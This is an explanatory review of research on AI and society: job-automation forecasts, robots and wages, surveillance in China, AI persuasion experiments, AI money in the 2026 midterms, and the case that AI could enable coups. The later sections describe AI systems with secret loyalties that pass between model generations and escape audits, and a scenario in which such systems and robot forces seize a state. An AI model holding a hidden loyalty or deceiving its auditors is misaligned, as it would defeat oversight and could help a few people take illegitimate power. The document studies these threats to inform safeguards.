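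Some occupations were shrinking long before 2013, so a better test is whether those rated at high risk did worse after 2013 than before. In *Will AI replace your job?*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr compared each occupation's growth in 2003–13 with its growth in 2013–23 and found no correlation between the change in growth and the risk score. In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, Handel (2026) likewise found that employment from 2010 to 2023 fitted the government's projections of gradual change much better than a forecast of mass job loss.

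The most recent test appears to support the ranking more. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024 and found that employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in medium-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. The 70 were not a representative sample, because they came from lists of the jobs in which Microsoft's AI assistant was most and least useful. The averages also give small occupations the same weight as large ones. Among the high-risk occupations, the number of telemarketers halved, as predicted, but the number of fashion and other models rose by 131%. Without the models, average employment in the high-risk group would have fallen by about 6%.

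A weak correlation can mean that technology had little effect or that the ranking was poor. The economist Gad Levanon makes this point about exposure rankings in general. The tests are strong evidence that the 2013 list was a poor guide to which jobs would disappear. They are also evidence against mass displacement by 2023, because total employment kept growing, but they cannot rule out smaller effects in occupations that the list misjudged.

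In 2013 Frey and Osborne rated journalists, scientists and software engineers as low-risk. By 2023 the technology had changed, and in their reappraisal they asked whether they had underestimated automation, but mostly stood by their view. They argued that radical originality would remain human because language models recombined existing work, and that long relationships built in person would too because the models had no bodies. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs". He and Osborne did expect the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear.

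They also wrongly suggested that language models might be close to their upper limit because training data and computing power could not grow much further. Broady and colleagues describe robots that recover after dropping an object, and language models that averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. They also cite Spotify's announcement that most of its developers now review code written by AI instead of writing it themselves. So the ranking was wrong both about modelling, which grew despite supposedly being in danger, and about programming, a supposedly safe job that became one of the things AI does best.

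### Industrial robots and local jobs

Researchers can also study automation by measuring a machine's effects after firms have bought it. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo examined 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 to measure the effects of industrial robots, which are reprogrammable machines that weld, paint or assemble without an operator.

They calculated how exposed each area was to robots from the industries it already had. Directly comparing areas with many robots and areas with few could have been misleading, because a local boom or slump might affect both robots and jobs. If an industry added 10 robots per thousand workers nationally and employed a fifth of an area's workers, it contributed 2 to that area's exposure. They also used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict the American figures, so that the estimate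 would reflect advances in robotics rather than the troubles of particular American industries.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by about 0.4 percentage points and its wages by about 0.8%, compared with less exposed areas. Nationally, they put the effects at about 0.2 percentage points and 0.4%, because other areas gain from the cheaper goods. Each robot replaced roughly 3.3 workers. The local losses were serious, but the total was some 400,000 workers, or about 0.3% of American employment.

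Studies of other countries found smaller losses or none. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) found that robots in 17 countries raised productivity without a clear effect on total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. In Germany, which had several times as many robots per worker as the United States, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs. Workers already in the factories mostly stayed with their employers and changed tasks, but young people found fewer factory jobs open to them.

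Studies of single firms can understate job losses because firms that buy robots often grow and hire. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge (2020) found that French firms that adopted robots added jobs, but competitors without robots lost more jobs than the adopters gained. Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that robots displace factory workers. Whether a country loses jobs overall seems to depend on how the rest of its economy employs the displaced workers and uses the savings from automation.

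### The radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his research on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The advice made sense on that premise, since an American doctor needs about five years after medical school to qualify as a radiologist.

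Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted more than 37,000 radiologists enrolled to treat patients under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, in 2023, and projected that the number would grow by about a quarter by 2055. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. The same year, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that radiology training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places and that radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015.

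The capability part of Hinton's forecast did not come true within five years, though it may well come true later. By 2017 software could match radiologists in tests on single conditions such as pneumonia, but it often did worse on scans from other hospitals, and each program covered only a few findings. On a set of 50 difficult cases in September 2025, radiologists got 83% right and the best general-purpose AI model got 30%. Two months later a newer model got 51%, more than the 45% trainee radiologists had scored.

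Hinton's larger mistake was to assume that machines able to read scans would replace radiologists. In one study that Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. Regulators and insurers usually want a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis. When hospitals switched from film to digital images, each radiologist could read more scans, but doctors also ordered more of them. Hinton told the Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But a machine that could only analyse images, however well, would not have justified closing the training programmes.

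### Two kinds of clerk

*Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, makes the rise in radiologists' pay less surprising. It compares two occupations that seemed doomed forty years ago. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled statements, while inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and worked out prices. Computers took over much of the routine work in both.

| | Change in pay | Change in jobs |
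|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks machines took over. Software did accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic, leaving them the harder problems. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. In stockrooms, scanners and inventory systems handled the tracking and pricing that had required training, leaving the counting and shelving. Almost anyone could now do the job, so more people entered it and pay fell.

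Growing demand for warehouse workers must account for some of the new inventory jobs. But higher demand alone would have pushed pay up, so the fall in pay supports the explanation. The same pattern appears across 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018, where pay rose by 18% for each standard deviation increase in the expertise a job required.

Total earnings, roughly estimated by multiplying pay by jobs, fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. Accounting clerks did worse on jobs and inventory clerks did worse on pay, a difference that a single "risk" score, like those of 2013, cannot show. Automation's effect can also change direction within one occupation. Amazon's systems first made warehouse work simpler, but Autor and Thompson expect its robots to leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

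### Acemoglu's low estimate of 2024

In May 2024 Acemoglu estimated what AI would add to the whole American economy over the next ten years. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* now belongs to the history of the subject, but its method is still useful because anyone can change the numbers. It rests on one multiplication:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

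Acemoglu used earlier research estimating that AI could do or speed up 19.9% of tasks and that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with AI assistants suggested labour savings of about 27%. Labour made up a little over half the cost of those tasks, so the total saving was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. He lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments had tested tasks that were easy for AI to learn. The year before, economists at Goldman Sachs had forecast a 7% rise in world output.

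Progress in AI has made three of Acemoglu's assumptions out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, for which firms often had to pay for their own systems, but one language model can now do many kinds of work at little extra cost. The 27% came from early chatbots that helped customer-service agents and writers, whereas newer systems can finish long tasks unaided. He also left out any large effect of AI on scientific research within the decade, but AI systems now produce original research themselves.

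If automation were profitable for 80% of the exposed tasks and saved half of the labour cost, the same formula would give a gain of about 4% over a decade. If AI could also do 60% of all tasks instead of 20%, the gain would be about 13%. Both figures fall well short of explosive economic growth, partly because the formula counts only savings on existing tasks, not new products and discoveries. It also assumes that employers adopt the automation, which they did not do in the case of the radiologists.

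## 2018 to 2026: surveillance, persuasion and lobbying as ways to manipulate institutions

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI over the next five years. The 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI laboratories, and one of them, Dario Amodei, now heads Anthropic. They expected states to suppress dissent by analysing the data they already collected in bulk, propagandists to tailor messages to individuals, and forgers to produce convincing video.

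These predictions rested on the argument that labour limits surveillance and persuasion. A secret police force can read only as many letters as its staff have time for, and a propagandist who writes to each voter personally cannot reach many voters. AI would weaken this trade-off between reaching more people and giving each one more attention. In one of the report's imagined scenarios, police come for a man at work because a prediction system has flagged his plans for a protest. Brundage and colleagues thought the danger was greatest in authoritarian states, but they also feared that democracies would find it harder to sustain truthful debate.

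Companies that build AI can also influence institutions by spending money on elections and proposing laws, which requires no new technology. Researchers have good evidence that AI can reduce local protest and change people's opinions, but much less evidence about effects on who wins elections, what becomes law or how long rulers stay in power.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence on surveillance comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They asked whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government to control unrest, and whether the government's demand for control helps the firms that make the software. To find out, they combined three sets of records:

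- 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources reported in China between 2014 and 2020
- 28,023 contracts that police and other public security agencies gave to facial-recognition firms
- the software that 7,837 such firms registered with the government

They then tracked each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, quarter by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest did, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than anticipating it.

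A fast-growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force, which would produce the same pattern. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to account for this. Thunder or heavy rain affects whether people gather on a day when protests are happening elsewhere in the country, but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. When the researchers counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

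Measuring whether the software worked was harder, because police buy the most where unrest is worst. Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest rose in different places in weather that tends to bring people out. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the result probably isn't explained by well-run places having both calmer residents and more software. The size of the reduction is uncertain, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

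High-resolution cameras alone had no detectable effect on unrest, but cameras combined with AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by more than half. This fits the 2018 argument, since footage is of little use until a person or software analyses it. Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Hiring fewer people makes rulers slightly less dependent on officers who might refuse an order, although the remaining officers could still do so.

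The suppliers benefited too. Firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. Some of these products were for commercial customers such as shops. The firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other government contracts in similar places, although few firms exported. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because unrest leads to purchases that pay for better software, which then discourages unrest.

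The data on unrest come from news reports in a country where the state controls the press. The results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event, which suggests that censorship does not explain them. A larger limitation is that evidence about local unrest does not show what keeps the government in power. Beraja and colleagues explicitly do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, and the Communist Party had ruled for more than sixty years before the first of these contracts. In November 2022, two years after their data end, protests against Covid restrictions broke out in many Chinese cities despite the cameras. The police later traced some protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

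### What changes opinions in experiments

The two largest sets of experiments on political persuasion by AI appeared on the same day in December 2025, one in *Science* and the other in *Nature*. In the *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

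The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, and the most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved them by 11.8. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain in points |
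|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

The last row is surprising because Brundage and colleagues had expected tailored messages to be a major danger. The other rows bear on who gains power. The method in the fourth row costs nothing, and the one in the third works on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the best persuaders need not be the few companies that can afford the largest models. With the third row's method, a model small enough for a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest gain, however, came from OpenAI's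 additional training of GPT-4o, and outsiders don't know how the company did it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore warn both that powerful organisations could gain an advantage and that people with few resources could build effective propaganda machines.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but models that made many claims got more of them wrong. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81% were accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model with all the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be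 inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models probably make more mistakes when they produce many claims quickly. Fact-checking would therefore make political chatbots more accurate without making them much less influential. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told AIhub that an argument containing only accurate claims can still mislead through what it leaves out.

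In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment involved 2,306 people about two months before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video adverts tested in earlier elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles the shifts were around 10 points, perhaps because Americans already had firm opinions about their candidates. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

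In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both papers, attributes the errors to imbalances in the models' knowledge.

Earlier studies had mostly compared AI with ordinary online workers, which left open whether experts could do better. A 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, added the best performers from a persuasion tournament and a group of elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than these experts too. The comparison used only text, so it does not cover in-person persuasion such as door-to-door canvassing.

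### Why large effects in experiments may mean few votes

People in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics, usually for money. Those in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real campaigns. Lin and colleagues asked people what they thought of the candidates and how they intended to vote. Those answers are closer to an election result than opinions about policy are, but the researchers could not observe how anyone voted.

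The number of people a campaign reaches matters as much as the effect on each person. Suppose that 5% of voters have such a conversation a month before an election, that 3 in every 100 of them switch sides, and that a third of those are still convinced on polling day. Then

share of voters who switch = 5% × 3% × 1/3 = 0.05%

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 0.1 percentage points. That would decide only an extremely close race. If half of all voters had the conversation, the margin would change by 1 percentage point.

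Older evidence also suggests caution. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. Chatbots may be more persuasive than these methods, but researchers would need to run similar field experiments with them to know by how much.

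A company whose chatbot people already use can reach voters more easily than a campaign, which would have trouble getting half the electorate to talk to its own chatbot. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation before the 2026 midterms, one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already seen election information in an AI search summary. A company could influence such people just by changing the instructions its model follows. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to those instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was crude, but a slight bias in how a chatbot describes two candidates would be much harder to detect.

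### AI in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first US national elections in which campaigns used generative AI on a large scale. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with about $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle. The project thought even the new figure was almost certainly too low, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Campaigns also used chatbots to talk to voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warned that these chatbots might give false information or make promises the candidate had not approved.

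Foreign governments also tried using AI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI said it had stopped. Its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, also tested popular chatbots. These consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

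The day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its claims. Someone who doubted the video and asked a chatbot about it could have received what looked like independent confirmation.

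Talarico won, as did Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan whom an AI-generated advert had shown laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Neither fake was enough to defeat its target, but both may still have had an effect. The two men might have won by more without them, and Democrats did well in many states that year.

Counts of adverts measure effort, but nobody can calculate from them how many votes the adverts changed. A few days before the election, researchers met at Georgetown University to discuss what they knew about AI in elections. In their summary of the meeting, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) write that fundamental questions remain about the technology's reliability and effectiveness.

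In January 2026 *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and twenty colleagues, including Rand and Bostrom. They use "swarm" to mean a large group of AI-controlled personas with lasting identities and memories. The personas join online communities, vary what they write so that they don't look coordinated, and adjust to the reactions they get. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm could influence them by faking a consensus, without having to win them over in long conversations.

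This could overcome the problem of reach, because people would meet the personas in places they already visit. But the paper is a warning based on what current systems can do, and it does not measure a swarm's effect on any election. That effect would be hard to measure, since a successful swarm looks like ordinary public opinion. Platforms could make swarms much more expensive by checking that accounts belong to real people, though this would also make it harder for dissidents to stay anonymous.

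### AI companies' money in the midterms

In the United States, a super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate. AI companies and investors supported two rival super PAC networks in 2026. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Anthropic is a major backer of the other network, Public First, which favours stricter rules. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

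The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York State's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Senate candidates backed by another AI group also lost in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Public First's network had more success in Colorado, where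 it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat.

White's total of $250 million includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio and lost. Her finding that the two industries' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called therefore covers both AI and cryptocurrency money. Most of the losing candidates were also Republicans in a bad year for their party, and many would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their adverts. The results show that money could not guarantee victory, but not how many votes it changed.

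Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. His analysis, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) explains that super PACs can report a high success rate without changing any result if they support safe candidates.

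Spending on safe seats can still influence what elected politicians do. Donors may gain access to lawmakers, and lawmakers may avoid conflict with anyone who could spend millions against them. Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors gain access in an earlier experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). When a political group asked for meetings with members of Congress, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if the group revealed that they would be meeting donors. Such access does not necessarily change legislation.

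Lobbying over AI laws has had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted such a ban. But technology companies also lobbied for changes to New York's RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to weaken it. This suggests that lobbying changed the law, though the governor may have had other reasons. Altman, whose company's president had helped to fund Leading the Future, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

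### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The contents surprised many of Anthropic's allies, because the company had presented itself as the developer most willing to accept strict rules. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The list omits the risk that a company or government might use an obedient model to take power.

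Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and test the models. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

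The sharpest criticism came from people who usually agree with Anthropic about the dangers of AI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. He linked to other critics, including Bores, whom the Anthropic-backed network had spent about $15 million trying to elect.

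Anthropic replied that the draft represented proposals it had advocated openly since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said congressional offices had wanted to know what those proposals would look like as a bill, and that the text did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers treat such a draft as what a company is asking for, so a weak text can become the starting point for negotiations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to rewrite the part about state laws because the wording was not precise enough. In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his staff had gone further than they were supposed to (EconoTimes, *Anthropic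 CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

Companies in many industries write draft legislation, and members of Congress are free to ignore it. Ignoring it may be harder with AI, because the developers know far more about their own models than anyone in government does. In this case other experts could point out the draft's weaknesses only because somebody had leaked it. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither Anthropic's proposals nor the FRONTIER Act.

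## 2025: the argument that a small group could seize power

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated did not cover the use of obedient AI to take over a state, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) had already examined in *AI-Enabled Coups*. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of a state by a few people who rely on AI where past plotters needed human supporters. Davidson and colleagues argue that a small group, or even one person, could carry one out in an established democracy. They think the people best placed to do so are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models.

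Davidson and colleagues' argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and persuasion, and some of it also requires robots that can replace soldiers. The research organisation Forethought published their report in April 2025, when no such systems existed, but they thought the systems could plausibly arrive within five to ten years. They call the risk "alarmingly high" without giving a probability, and believe that precautions could make it very low.

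### Why a coup needs other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, many of the soldiers held back, and one commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within hours, the lawmakers had voted to end martial law.

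However, plotters don't need most of the army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson explained this with political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers who prefer the old government conclude that they are alone and go along with the coup, which makes the announcement true. A tenth of an army can defeat an opposed majority this way.

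Small coups of this kind have mostly succeeded in countries with weak institutions. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them were in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution. In those countries Davidson worries more about an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader also needs helpers, and usually has to offer them a respectable justification.

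### The three risk factors

The first risk factor is that leaders could staff an institution with AI systems that obey only them. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The makers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified which comes first. Davidson told AXRP that current law might allow designers to program such robots simply to obey the president. Better rules are hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. Commanders may also be reluctant to accept a robot that sometimes refuses orders they insist are lawful.

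The second is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its stated purpose. Davidson and colleagues think senior executives of AI companies are the most likely to create one. If AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors, a loyalty could pass between generations and eventually reach systems that the government or the army buys.

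The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they have good safety reasons to keep the most dangerous abilities from the public. Many employees can still use those models because the company needs their research. If AI did the research, a few executives or officials might be the only people left with access. Even a short delay before others got access could then matter a great deal, because AI might be improving much faster. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research.

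Each of these makes the others more likely. In a scenario set in 2030, a fictional official called Nathan Reeves runs a single US government AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has those systems make all later ones secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation has the expertise to detect the loyalty. The army deploys the later systems, and combat robots surround the White House as Reeves declares himself head of state. The scenario depends heavily on there being only one project, because a rival with similar abilities might have found the hidden loyalty.

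### From loyal machines to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways in which someone could gain control of enough military AI for a coup:

- The army gives its machines a flawed chain of command, so that they obey one person even when the order is illegal.
- The machines have a secret loyalty to someone outside the chain of command.
- Someone with far better hacking abilities than everyone else disables some of the machines and takes over others.
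- Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI designs and builds a new force in secret, using automated factories.

The first three are possible only after the state has deployed autonomous weapons widely. The fourth doesn't depend on that, but it requires an industrial base that one person controls and nobody inspects, so it is the hardest to imagine happening at short notice. Davidson and colleagues think a company that had openly come to dominate industry could convert its factories to making weapons when the government tried to break it up.

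AI could also help with older methods of seizing power. A president with exclusive access to excellent strategic advice from AI might win large majorities, find legal loopholes and enforce neglected laws only against opponents. Officers might come to rely on one AI adviser, and whoever controlled it could tell them all at once that a coup had already succeeded, as plotters have done by capturing radio stations.

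Davidson and colleagues expect widespread job losses from automation to cause turmoil, which tends to precede coups. They also think a government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. But their main argument requires machines to replace only soldiers, officials and AI researchers, who are a small part of the workforce. Wider automation would matter more after a seizure of power, when it would weaken strikes against the new rulers.

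### How many AI workers one developer could run

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading developer could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI systems, each doing the work of a person. They start from a forecast by Epoch AI that the largest company will have computing power equal to 100 million H100 chips. Each chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and a company typically gets about 40% of that in practice:

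10^8 chips × 2 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 10^23 operations per second

They divide this by an estimate of the human brain's computation, 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. An AI system can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker does about 1,800, so each copy counts as nearly five people.

| Operations per second for one brain | AI copies | Equivalent human workers |
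|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10^15 | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10^17 | 1 million | 5 million |
| 10^18 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

The last row is an addition, based on the upper end of the range Restrepo cites in his work on wages. The answer therefore depends mostly on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of 10,000. Davidson and colleagues think the larger results are more plausible, because recent progress suggests that human-level work needs less computation than the high estimates imply, and because AI researchers would find ways to reduce it further.

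The calculation also assumes that AI software uses computation as efficiently as the brain, and that the developer uses all its chips to run AI workers. A company that used nine-tenths of its chips to train new models and serve customers would have a tenth as many workers. Amodei uses figures near the middle of the range. Fortune (2026) reported his description of a "country of geniuses in a data center" with 50 million inhabitants, and he later wrote of 100 million.

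Davidson and colleagues compare their result with the roughly 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide. With 500 million AI workers, one developer could easily do more intellectual work than every weapons laboratory on earth. With 500,000, it would have the equivalent of one-fortieth of the global research workforce, which is still a great deal for one organisation but doesn't guarantee superiority over a large state. Even billions of digital workers would have to wait for physical experiments and factories. Robots could do some of that work, and Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1. But someone would first have to build the robots in large numbers, which would be hard to hide.

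### What researchers know about secret loyalties

In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Researchers had trained models to deceive their users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. By 2026, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a machine-learning conference, researchers could already create simple secret loyalties in open-weight models that escaped black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question the finished model.

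The same paper mentions a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users caught searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. This loyalty was not secret, since users could see the searches, and xAI said it had not intended the behaviour. But the case shows that a company can unknowingly release a model that defers to the company's owner.

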